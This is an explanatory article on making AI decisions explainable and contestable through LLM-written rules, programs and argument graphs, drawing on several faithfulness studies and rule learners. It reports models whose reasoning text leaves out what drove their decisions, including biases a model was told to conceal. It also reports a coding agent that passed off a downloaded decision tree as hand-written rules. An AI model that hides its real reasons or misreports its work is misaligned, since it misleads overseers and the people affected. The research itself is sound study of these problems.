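# Using Rules, Programs and Arguments Written by Language Models to Explain and Contest Decisions

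## What it means to explain and to contest a model's decision

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. People can ask it questions whose answers affect other people, such as whether a lender should approve a loan, whether an employer should interview an applicant or whether a claim is true. The reasons an LLM gives are hard to check, and its errors are hard to correct. One line of research therefore has the LLM help write or fill in something people can read, such as a set of rules, a program, a logical proof or a scored set of arguments, and uses that instead of the network for the last step of the decision.

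A cancelled museum grant shows why this is needed. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an advisory body that the Trump administration created to cut federal spending, used ChatGPT to find grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities that related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked it for a yes or a no and a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. One grant gave the High Point Museum in North Carolina $349,000 to replace its ageing heating and cooling equipment. According to court documents reported in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026), ChatGPT answered yes, on the ground that better preservation conditions fitted the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences", and DOGE cancelled the grant.

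The decision came with a reason, but the reason is of little use to the museum. The same court documents list eleven grants for heating and cooling equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two, the second for "addressing environmental sustainability". Most such projects are likely to aim at better conditions for a collection, so the stated reason does not explain why ChatGPT flagged this grant and not the nine others. Asking ChatGPT to elaborate would produce more text of the same kind. And if the museum refuted the sentence about diverse audiences, ChatGPT could still give the same answer.

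### Interpretable, faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. A reader can tell whether ChatGPT's sentence about the museum is plausible by reading it, but can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is faithful.

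Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four requirements. The steps of the explanation must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on those steps, not on some other factor that they rationalize. The explanation must be complete, including every critical cause but not necessarily every internal computation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound by the standards of its field. Soundness fits poorly with the other requirements, and Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strict, since a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning faithfully. For somebody disputing a decision, completeness probably matters most, because the factor worth challenging may be the one that the explanation omits.

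A model is interpretable when a person can follow its working directly, as with a short decision tree. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. The argument is that an added explanation is separate from the model and, if it is simpler, will misdescribe the model somewhere. A person disputing a decision cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong about their case. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Interpretable models avoid this problem because they "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes", as Rudin puts it in a passage quoted in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024).

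Nobody can write an LLM out as a short decision tree, however. Some researchers have trained networks with sparser connections, which are easier to analyse, but Barez and colleagues note that performance drops as sparsity rises, and that recovering it would require impractically large models. People who design systems that use rules, programs or arguments accept that the network is opaque and try to limit what it does.

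### Whether the reasoning text names what drove the answer

Many LLMs write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers often treat this text, called the chain-of-thought, as an explanation of the answer. Barez and colleagues had an LLM classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on this text accurately describing the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

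Experimenters can test that assumption without looking inside the network. They add a cue to a question, keep the cases where the answer switches to match the cue, and check whether the reasoning text mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the cue is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Barez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues used similar cues and found that the reasoning text mentioned them in only about 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

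Planted hints such as a professor's opinion are artificial and rarely appear in real loan files. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) devised a stronger test that uses ordinary decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. An LLM first read 30 inputs for each task and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it then wrote two versions of an application, one that made the attribute prominent and one that removed or reversed it, and the model under test decided both. Arcuschin and colleagues concluded that an attribute influenced the decision if decisions flipped in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain after correcting for the number of attributes tested. They called the influence unverbalised if the model's reasoning text cited the attribute as a justification in no more than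 30% of the flipped cases. Repeating the attribute from the application did not count as citing it.

On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants with a majority religion. Its stated reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, but the model approved one and refused the other. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but said in the approval that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An applicant who appealed the refusal by arguing about debt would not have addressed the sentence about religion that changed the decision.

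All seven models in the study showed at least one unverbalised influence. The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and the models did cite many other influential attributes. The method also relies on LLMs to write the paired applications and to judge what the reasoning text cites. A rewritten application can change more than the intended attribute, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes for such reasons. But the method performed well when Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model. It detected 85% of the biases that the model was told to conceal and wrongly flagged none of those that the model stated.

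*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of whether it matters how the influential information reaches the model. Fifteen open-weight models received a clue to the user's preferences, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Across conditions, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference. In every model, the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the clue came through the tool than in the message, and less often when the preference had to be inferred than when it was stated. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. An instruction to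 attribute all information to its source narrowed the difference in unrecorded tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. A system that decides from a case file receives its facts much as these models did when they had to infer the preference from documents returned by a tool, so its reasoning text may also fail to record what influenced the decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), however, found that a model's explanation of one decision helped observers predict its decision on a similar case. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in prediction. They also led all five observing models to the wrong prediction in 5% to 15% of cases. For example, in one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved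 when the sexes were swapped.

The difficulty of the task also matters. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all eleven models it tested followed simple hints without mentioning them, some far more than others, but rarely did so with hints that took work to use. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* fairly objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so an omission does not prove that the text is a fabrication. This is little help to the loan applicant, because an accurate but incomplete account can still misdirect an appeal. The applicant may not see the reasoning text at all. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that users see.

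### From explaining to contesting

Even when an explanation names something specific that the person affected can supply, supplying it may not change the decision. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested this on small open models. Each model chose among several candidates and named a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence stating that fact to the profile and ran the choice again. With three models and four candidates, the added sentence moved the choice to the edited candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three with six candidates.

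A decision is contestable if people can dispute it at a specific point and the outcome changes when the dispute is justified. Freedman and colleagues argue that LLMs lack contestability because users can object through further prompts, but nothing guarantees that a justified objection will change the outcome. They consider contestability and explainability requirements for AI systems in general, citing Henin and Le Métayer (2022), Lyons and colleagues (2021) and Leofante and colleagues (2024). According to Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, the last of these works, *Contestable AI needs computational argumentation*, classifies the field by what people contest, who contests it and how.

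The museum's case fits that scheme and shows that people can contest a decision without an explanation of it. Associations of scholars and writers contested the mass termination of the grants by suing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), a federal district judge ruled for them in May 2026 because DOGE had no authority over the grants and because the terminations violated free speech and equal protection. None of those grounds required anyone to find out why ChatGPT had flagged the air-conditioning. Conversely, a lender could provide a perfectly faithful printout of its calculation and offer no way to amend it.

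*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between most explanation methods, which describe the model's reasoning but treat it as fixed, and contestable systems, which let people revise it. In the paper's example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the system recomputes, which may reverse the recommendation.

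Leofante and colleagues favour argumentation for this purpose because it combines conflict resolution, explanation and interaction. "Needs" in their title seems too strong, since people can also dispute a rule or a line of a program. But argumentation lets them add a new objection without rewriting what is already there. In all these designs, a correction can be local, changing only one case, such as by removing the flag from the High Point grant. It can also be global, changing shared rules and therefore later cases, such as by removing the idea that wider public access counts as DEI. Neither kind of correction is worth much if the system accepts every objection, including mistaken ones.

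### Rules, programs, solvers and argument graphs

The readable part of such a system, called the symbolic part, is the rules, program, logic or argument graph that a computer executes step by step using fixed operations. A neurosymbolic system uses both a neural network and a symbolic part.

A rule has a condition and a consequence. For example, a lender might refuse a loan if debt payments exceed 40% of income and nobody guarantees the loan. An applicant can reply that the condition is false in their case, or that 40% is the wrong limit.

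Programs are longer sequences of instructions. The lender's program could add up the debts, look up the limit for the type of loan and pass the result to further rules. Anyone checking the decision could inspect the value at each step.

A solver is a program that uses logic to determine whether a set of statements is consistent, or whether one statement follows from others. Given the lender's policy and the applicant's circumstances, it can establish that refusal follows, or that two clauses of the policy conflict. A solver cannot process ordinary prose, so someone must first translate the prose into logic or code that a machine can execute. This translation is called formalisation.

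An argument graph links arguments that attack or support one another. Freedman and colleagues use a kind called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). Each argument in a QBAF starts with a base score from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula, called the gradual semantics, computes its final strength from that score and from the arguments that attack or support it. One of their examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. An LLM wrote a supporting argument that the works were once controversial, with a score of 0.85, and an attacking argument that precise historical records were not available, with a score of 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system labelled it true.

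### The jobs a language model can have

An LLM can play different roles in such a system, and its role affects where its mistakes appear. One role is to write the rules. Given past loan applications and their outcomes, the LLM proposes conditions that separate good loans from bad, and people can read these conditions before anyone applies them. The rules can then decide cases without the LLM, so an error at this stage is a bad rule that people can see.

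Where an organisation already has a written policy, the LLM can translate it into logic for a solver. If the LLM mistranslates the policy, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong statement, and its proof will look as sound as one based on a correct translation.

The rules may be settled while the facts still have to be extracted from letters, scans or photographs. An LLM or another neural network can extract them, for instance by classifying whether the applicant has a guarantor. A neural predicate is a yes-or-no fact or category that a network supplies to the symbolic part of the system in this way. The applicant can see which fact the system used and dispute it, but can't see how the network arrived at it.

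An LLM can write the arguments in an argument graph, score them, or both. Freedman and colleagues used LLMs for both, without special training, and regard the scores as so subjective that human raters would probably disagree widely. They call the graph a faithful explanation in the sense that people can inspect both it and the formula that combines the scores, but neither explains why the LLM gave an argument 0.85 rather than 0.6.

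In the remaining arrangement, the LLM or another trained model makes the decisions, and the rules only describe its behavior. Researchers extract the rules by observing the model and measure their fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the model give the same answer. Rudin's objection applies fully here. Someone who finds a bad rule has learned something about the model, perhaps something important, but deleting the rule doesn't change how the model decides.

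## Rules that a language model writes from labelled examples

Computer programs learned rules from labelled examples, such as past loans marked as repaid or not, long before LLMs existed. Older programs that do this search through possible conditions and measure how well each one separates the two outcomes. They can only combine conditions of a fixed form, such as "income above 40,000", and they ignore what the column names in the data mean. An LLM can draw on its training to guess that debt matters for repayment. It can also write conditions that are hard to search for, such as a text pattern that finds a blood test result in a doctor's note.

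Applying the rules to a new case requires checking whether their conditions hold. If ordinary code can do this, the LLM has no further part in the decision. If the conditions need interpretation, an LLM has to judge them each time, so a neural network again makes part of the decision.

### How CLIPPER builds a rule set

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a rule learner, CLIPPER, by replacing one part of an older program, SLIPPER, with an LLM. Cohen and Singer (1999) introduced SLIPPER in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*. Both programs produce a list of rules with positive weights that all count towards one outcome, such as earning more than $50,000 a year. A single default rule applies to everyone and counts against that outcome. To decide a case, the program adds up the default and the weights of the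 rules whose conditions hold, and predicts the outcome if the total is above zero. Rules that don't apply contribute nothing, so listing the ones that do explains the decision completely.

Both programs also use boosting, which in each round gives more weight to the examples that the existing rules handle badly. CLIPPER first weights the training examples so that the positive ones (people who earn more than $50,000) and the negative ones each have a total weight of one half. It then draws a sample of up to 100 examples, with those that have more weight more likely to be chosen, and sends it to the LLM as a table. It asks the LLM for a single rule, written as a short Python function that returns True when several conditions all hold. SLIPPER differs mainly at this step, where it builds the rule by a greedy search, adding one condition at a time, and afterwards prunes the conditions that don't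 generalise.

CLIPPER runs the new function on all the training data, including examples outside the sample. Let p be the total weight of the positive examples that the rule covers, and q the total weight of the negative examples that it covers. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

rule weight = ½ ln(p / q)

Suppose p is 0.30 and q is 0.05. Their ratio is 6, its natural logarithm is about 1.79, and the rule weight is about 0.90.

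CLIPPER keeps the rule only if it scores higher than an adjustment of the default would. It scores the rule as √p − √q, which is about 0.32. It scores the default in the same way, using the total weights of the two classes. These are equal in the first round, so the default scores zero and CLIPPER keeps the rule.

CLIPPER then multiplies the weight of each covered positive example by e^−0.90, or about 0.41, and the weight of each covered negative example by e^0.90, or about 2.45. The covered positives and the covered negatives now have the same total weight, about 0.12 (0.30 × 0.41 and 0.05 × 2.45). If the LLM proposed the same rule again, that rule would get a weight of zero, so the next rule has to capture something new. CLIPPER rescales all the example weights to sum to 1, draws a new sample and repeats the process.

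In this example, positives make up only 36% of the total weight after the first round, because the rule has accounted for many of them. The default now scores √0.64 − √0.36, or 0.20, and the next rule has to score higher. If it doesn't, CLIPPER discards it and lowers the default instead.

One published run used 250 records from a US census dataset. The LLM's first rule covered married people aged 30 or over who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked at least 40 hours a week. In this version of CLIPPER, the LLM could also call a counting tool that returned p and q for any condition. The tool showed that the age limit reduced q from 0.021 to 0.016 without reducing p. CLIPPER kept the rule, and the formula gives it a weight of just over 1. A later rule about married executives covered more positive weight than negative, but CLIPPER rejected it because changing the default gained more.

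### How accurate the rules are

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight two-outcome prediction tasks using tabular data: income, reoffending (the COMPAS data), repayment of a home equity credit line (HELOC), stroke, college attendance, response to bank marketing, loss of telephone customers and the safety of drinking water. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap LLM, and repeated each test with ten random training sets. For comparison, they first ran 12 existing interpretable learners and chose SLIPPER as the strongest rule learner.

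The clearest evidence that the LLM writes good rules comes from a test in which SLIPPER was also limited to samples of 100, so that the two systems differed only in what wrote the rules. CLIPPER had the lower average error at all nine training set sizes, for example 22.5% against 23.4% with 1,200 examples.

However, SLIPPER does not normally need samples, because its search can use every training example. But showing the LLM 200 or 400 examples at a time slightly increased CLIPPER's error on a separate set of development tasks. When SLIPPER used all the data, CLIPPER had a lower error only up to about 500 training examples. With 2,000, SLIPPER's error was 21.3%, compared with 22.2% for CLIPPER with the counting tool.

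CLIPPER did better when the prompt also included hints, a table of the best single condition for each column. With hints, it beat full-data SLIPPER at eight of the nine sizes and lost only at 2,000 examples, by 21.6% to 21.3%. SLIPPER's search produces the hints, so the most accurate version of CLIPPER still relies partly on the older method.

Two other learners that use no LLM did about as well as CLIPPER with hints. With 1,200 examples, CLIPPER with hints and boosted stumps (a weighted sum of up to 15 single-condition tests) both had an error of 21.7%, and RuleFit, which combines rules with a linear formula, had 21.8%. Kumar and colleagues report these figures in an appendix but leave boosted stumps and RuleFit out of their main comparison because they class them as ensembles instead of rule learners. However, a sum of 15 single conditions seems no harder to read than a CLIPPER rule set.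 Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to use an LLM for tables with a reasonable number of examples.

CLIPPER's rule sets are usually short. The median ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data, although one version, given 2,000 examples, produced between 1 and 74 rules. Each rule can contain several conditions. Testing whether people make better use of short rule sets requires experiments with people.

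To see how much the LLM's background knowledge contributed, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns, categories and outcomes with meaningless codes. With 250 training examples, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which does not use names, had an average error of 23.1% on the same tasks, so the LLM did better than SLIPPER only when it had the real names. The effect varied by task. Error rose by 3.3 percentage points for drinking water and 2.5 for reoffending, but fell by 2.2 for college attendance, where the LLM's background knowledge may have been misleading.

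Background knowledge should matter more for text, and CLIPPER's lead was much larger there. On five tasks, each either spotting spam or judging whether a review was positive, both programs could test only which words a text contained. With 750 examples, CLIPPER's error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. CLIPPER's error fell to 14.8% when it could also write regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters.

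The LLM may have seen these well-known datasets in training, so Kumar and colleagues added a collection of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended. With 750 examples, CLIPPER with regular expressions again did best, with an error of 6.9% against 8.4% for SLIPPER. Its error was 9.0% when restricted to single words, so its lead on the new data depended on the richer patterns and not on better knowledge of words. SLIPPER also did better on a harder medical task, choosing the right one of 55 medical calculators from a patient's notes. With 3,302 training notes, it was right 30.9% of the time and CLIPPER 28.5%.

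CLIPPER's rules can also return a value instead of a yes or no. One finds a patient's age by looking for a number followed by "-year-old". Across ten kinds of value in patient notes, such as sodium level and heart rate, 96.1% of the values the rules returned were correct, and the rules found 91.4% of the values requested. Patterns that Kumar and colleagues developed with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 97.0% and 93.7%. Rules like these could do some of what a neural predicate does, and people can read how they extract the fact.

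Writing one rule at a time reduces error. With 1,200 examples, CLIPPER had an error of 22.4%, compared with 24.8% when the same LLM wrote a complete classifier in a single attempt. The comparison is a little unfair to the single attempt, because the whole classifier had to pass one test, and if it failed, only the default prediction was left. Replacing boosting with a simpler method, which removes the examples each rule covers before asking for the next rule, raised CLIPPER's error only to 22.5%.

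### Repairing a whole set of rules

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM first writes a whole set of rules for classifying text or extracting information from it. RuleChef then groups the rules' mistakes by type, and the LLM proposes patches that add, change or delete rules. RuleChef tests each patch on held-back examples and accepts it if precision rises or if the F1 score does not fall. Precision is the share of the rules' answers that are correct, and F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the correct answers that the rules find.

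RuleChef's rules have no learned weights. If two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority wins, so a reader only needs to find the winning rule, whereas a reader of a CLIPPER decision has to add up several rules. Precision on the held-back examples breaks ties. RuleChef discounts the precision of rules that matched only a few examples, so that a rule with two correct matches out of two does not outrank one with 95 out of 100.

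Testing repairs on held-back examples improves the resulting rules. Kovács and colleagues used RuleChef to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Rules from a single round of prompting scored an F1 of 74.2 for information with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 7.4 for names, places and other information that depends on meaning. Repairs without the test raised the score for meaning-dependent information to 38.2 but lowered the score for regular formats to 63.2, as the repairs began to fit the particular failures in the prompt. With the test, the scores were 83.5 for regular formats and 44.4 for meaning-dependent information. These scores come from single runs, and repeated runs varied by about 3 points.

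RuleChef favours rules that are rarely wrong over rules that cover everything. It sorted questions from bank customers into five types with 97.6% precision but only 61.0% recall, because more than a third of the questions matched no rule. Kumar and colleagues ran RuleChef and CLIPPER on these five types with the same LLM, and CLIPPER had the lower error in all 50 runs. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%.

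Much of that gap comes from the questions that no RuleChef rule matched. These were about half of the total in these runs, and Kumar and colleagues assigned them to the most common type. An organisation could instead pass them to a person or an LLM, as RuleChef allows. This would probably reduce the overall error, but no readable rule would explain the decisions made by an LLM.

People can also repair RuleChef's rules by describing what is wrong with them. In the court decisions, a rule for quantities wrongly matched case numbers such as 1432/03. Kovács and colleagues attached a one-sentence instruction to that rule and to two others, and the LLM revised the set in 92 seconds. The F1 score rose from 5.7 to 35.6 for quantities and by 3.4 and 0.6 points for the other two categories, but fell by 2.7 points for a category that had received no instruction. RuleChef can also learn from an existing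 model's answers instead of human labels, in which case the rules imitate that model.

### Rules that a language model has to apply

Some useful conditions are difficult to write as code. One rule for predicting which headlines attract readers is that "headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity". A program can search for the word "surprising", but many surprising headlines don't contain it.

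The headline rule comes from a system called RLIE. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, have an LLM propose rules in ordinary language and then apply each rule separately to each case. The LLM answers +1 if the rule favours the positive outcome, −1 if it favours the negative one and 0 if the rule does not apply. RLIE discards rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the training cases. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns a weight for each rule and converts the weighted answers into a probability:

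probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …))

Each z is the LLM's answer for one rule, each w is that rule's weight, and b is a constant. A penalty on large weights pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. RLIE sends the 20 cases with the largest errors back to the LLM, which revises the rules or adds new ones, and keeps at most ten rules.

In one run, the task was to predict which of two tweets people would share more. A rule favouring an authentic personal voice had a weight of 0.223, and one favouring clarity had a weight of 0.178. If no other rule applied and the constant were zero, a tweet favoured by both rules would have a 60% probability of being shared more. If the rules favoured different tweets, the more personal one would have a 51% probability.

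With DeepSeek-V3.2, RLIE was more accurate than asking the LLM directly on all six tasks that Yang and colleagues tried. It detected deceptive reviews with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for a direct question and 65.3% for a question with worked examples. The gain was small for predicting how often a paper would be cited, at 64.6% compared with 62.5%.

Yang and colleagues then gave the finished rules back to the LLM and let it make the final decision. DeepSeek's accuracy fell on every task, though on some only slightly. When the prompt also included the weights, its accuracy in detecting AI-written text was 85.2%, compared with 90.7% for logistic regression. For a smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy on this task dropped from 87.6% to 75.9%, but the same model did slightly better on headlines when it had the rules and weights. Adding logistic regression's prediction to the prompt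 did not reliably help either.

Whether logistic regression or the LLM makes the final decision affects explanation as well as accuracy. The rules and weights faithfully explain how logistic regression turns the LLM's answers into a decision. If the LLM decides instead, they are only part of its prompt, and it may give them any importance or none. An organisation could show an applicant the same printout of rules and weights in either case.

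In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a rubric of ten yes-or-no features and checks each case against them, and logistic regression weights the answers to classify the case. In each round, the LLM receives the classification errors and a record of how much accuracy changes when each feature is left out. It then proposes a new rubric, which replaces the old one only if accuracy improves in cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

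In the HELOC credit risk data, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 50.7% of the time when it classified applicants directly from a text version of their credit reports. Half of the applicants in the test set were at risk, so this was about as accurate as random guessing. The model called about 81% of them at risk. With the evolved rubric, accuracy rose to 69.0% and errors were more evenly balanced. On news topics, however, accuracy fell from 89.7% with direct classification to 81.3% with the evolved rubric.

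The credit result is less impressive next to other methods. Butler and colleagues tested on three splits of the data with only about 100 applicants each, and they did not run a standard machine-learning model on the original columns. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, boosted stumps trained on 250 HELOC applicants were 69.4% accurate without an LLM. The evolved rubric therefore seems mainly to have made up for the LLM's weakness with tables of numbers, although the two groups prepared the data differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

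The LLM's second task also looks unnecessary for the final rubric, because all ten features are numerical thresholds, which a line of code can check without error and with almost no computation. One example is "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40", which concerns how much of their available credit applicants have used. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM's mistakes can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and recommend measuring the accuracy of its answers separately.

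### Code that runs without the model

In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) have the LLM write the conditions for structured data as code from the start. They used 4,500 profiles of company founders, 9% of whom had succeeded. In one call, GPT-5.2 received 120 profiles and wrote 30 yes-or-no rules, each a single Python expression. One rule checks whether a founder attended one of the world's 50 top-ranked universities and has sold a company or taken one public.

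A program then ran the first 30 rules on all 4,500 founders. An LLM would have had to give 135,000 answers to do the same, and its answers might have changed from one run to the next. The program was meant to keep the rules that covered between 1% and 50% of founders and picked out successful ones more often than chance would explain. Logistic regression combined the surviving rules. In a second call, the LLM received information about the groups of founders that the rules had failed to separate and wrote 30 more rules. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) extends the approach to clinical data and has an LLM write and revise an entire rule program.

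Of the founders the final rules selected, 37.5% had succeeded, compared with 30.0% of those GPT-4o selected when it judged founders directly. But on the F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, the rules scored 25.0 and GPT-4o 25.7. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the stated precision and recall of the final rules imply an F0.5 of nearly 30. The program also selected the rules using all 4,500 founders, including those on whom Mahesh and colleagues later measured accuracy, which probably inflated the result. The experiment is better evidence that the approach is cheap and repeatable than that it is more accurate.

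### What a reader can check

If the conditions are code, anyone who has the data about a case can rerun the rules and get the same answer. They can see which condition failed and calculate what would have changed the outcome. For example, the first census rule does not apply to a married graduate aged 29 who works full time, but it would add just over 1 to her total when she turns 30. She can work out whether that is enough to change the prediction without asking anyone to explain it.

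If an LLM judges whether a rule's conditions are met, the reader can repeat the arithmetic but not the judgement. In one set of headline rules that RLIE learned, the rule about surprise had a weight of 0.039, one about relatable content had 0.005, and one about urgency had zero. Ignoring the constant, whenever the rule about surprise applies, the prediction depends on whether the LLM considers the headline surprising, and neither the rule nor its weight explains that judgement.

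A reader can still dispute an answer to a narrow question more easily than an overall verdict. But the unstated influences described earlier can affect an LLM's narrow answers too, whereas they can't affect a threshold applied by code. For example, if a lender's rubric included the question of whether an applicant's circumstances were stable, a sentence about religion could sway the LLM's answer, just as it swayed whole loan decisions in the experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues.

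A rule written as code can be precise and still test for the wrong thing. One of CLIPPER's rules for extracting a patient's sex returns "Female" if the notes contain the word "woman", "female" or "girl". It would therefore return "Female" for a man whose notes say he lives with a woman. Other rules might outvote this one, but an LLM that reads the whole sentence would be less likely to make the mistake. But anyone who reads the rule can see the problem, and can test the rule on as many notes as they like.

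Readable rules do not show how they were produced. Kumar and colleagues also asked general-purpose coding agents to study 250 examples and write a readable classifier. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using the model Sol downloaded standard machine-learning software instead. In one of these runs, it trained a decision tree and copied out the branches as if-then statements, which looked like any other set of rules. When the instructions forbade this, Sol's average error on seven of the tasks rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The origin of the rules may not matter to a person disputing a decision, because the rules decide the case either way. It matters more if an organisation defends a rule as the product of expert reasoning.

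### Readable rules that are biased or spurious

The census rule about married graduates is accurate and easy to read, but it would be unlawful in a loan decision in the United States, where lenders may not discriminate by marital status. While looking for a later rule, the LLM also tested, but did not use, a condition that applied only to people recorded as "Husband". CLIPPER's scoring removes rules that the training data contradict, but it does not remove stereotypes that the data support. Because the LLM relies on column names, it may try such conditions sooner than a search would.

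A reader can at least recognise marital status as a problem, but other conditions can have a similar effect without mentioning a protected characteristic. Among the founders, 11.9% had attended one of the ten top-ranked universities, and they succeeded 2.18 times as often as founders in general. The dataset counts a founder as successful if the company went public, was acquired or raised more than $500 million. Those outcomes depend partly on investors. If investors prefer graduates of famous universities, the rule's predictions reproduce that preference, but the code would be the same if those graduates really were better founders.

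A rule can also describe a coincidence. The rule with the highest success rate in the founder study selects people with a background in cybersecurity, who succeeded 6.54 times as often as the average. It covers 0.38% of the dataset, or about 17 people, about ten of whom succeeded. Mahesh and colleagues had set a minimum of 1%, or 45 people, but four of the five second-round rules that they list as the best fall below it. Readers can easily think of reasons why cybersecurity experts would do well, which makes the rule convincing even though the evidence is thin. RuleChef's faulty rule for quantities also looked accurate on little evidence, since it matched only twice on the held-back examples and was right both times.

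Reading the rules is therefore not enough to find these faults. Yang and colleagues warn that their rules may contain biases or spurious correlations, and recommend testing them on different groups of people. Butler and colleagues had to count the LLM's errors separately for each class to discover that it called most credit applicants at risk, because an accuracy of 50.7% could also have meant that the task was hard. Both checks require the outcomes of many cases, which a lender has but an applicant who receives only the rule that led to a refusal does not.

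## Rules recovered from a model that is already trained

An organisation may already use a trained model and want rules that describe how the model decides. Rules learned to predict true labels, such as whether borrowers repaid, can fail at this because they correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a lender's model is right about 90 of 100 applicants. Rules that are right about all 100 are 100% accurate, but their fidelity, the share of applicants on which they agree with the model, is only 90%. Rules that match every decision the model made, including its ten mistakes, have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. This second set describes the model better, especially its decisions about the ten applicants it got wrong.

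### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees to the outputs of trained neural networks. Researchers call a simple model fitted this way a surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that must match the original model on every possible input from those whose fidelity researchers only measure on a sample. For an LLM that reads free text, researchers normally measure the fidelity of the rules only on a sample. Simpler surrogates tend to match the original model less closely. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that this trade-off is easier to manage when the surrogate covers fewer cases, such as only those that resemble one applicant.

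A surrogate's measured fidelity depends on the inputs used to test it. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the test inputs lay far from the case the surrogate was meant to explain. The surrogate fitted those distant inputs better, so its average score hid a poorer fit near the case. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate for a network that predicted house prices. Both models were trained on the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity, where 1 is a perfect match, held up on the tenth of homes with the highest incomes but fell to 0.289 on the tenth with the lowest. A lender could therefore report high average fidelity even if the rules extracted from its model misdescribed how the model treats poor applicants.

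### How J-Miner finds its rules

Most older methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use the model's inner layers. They first fine-tuned small LLMs to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary messages.

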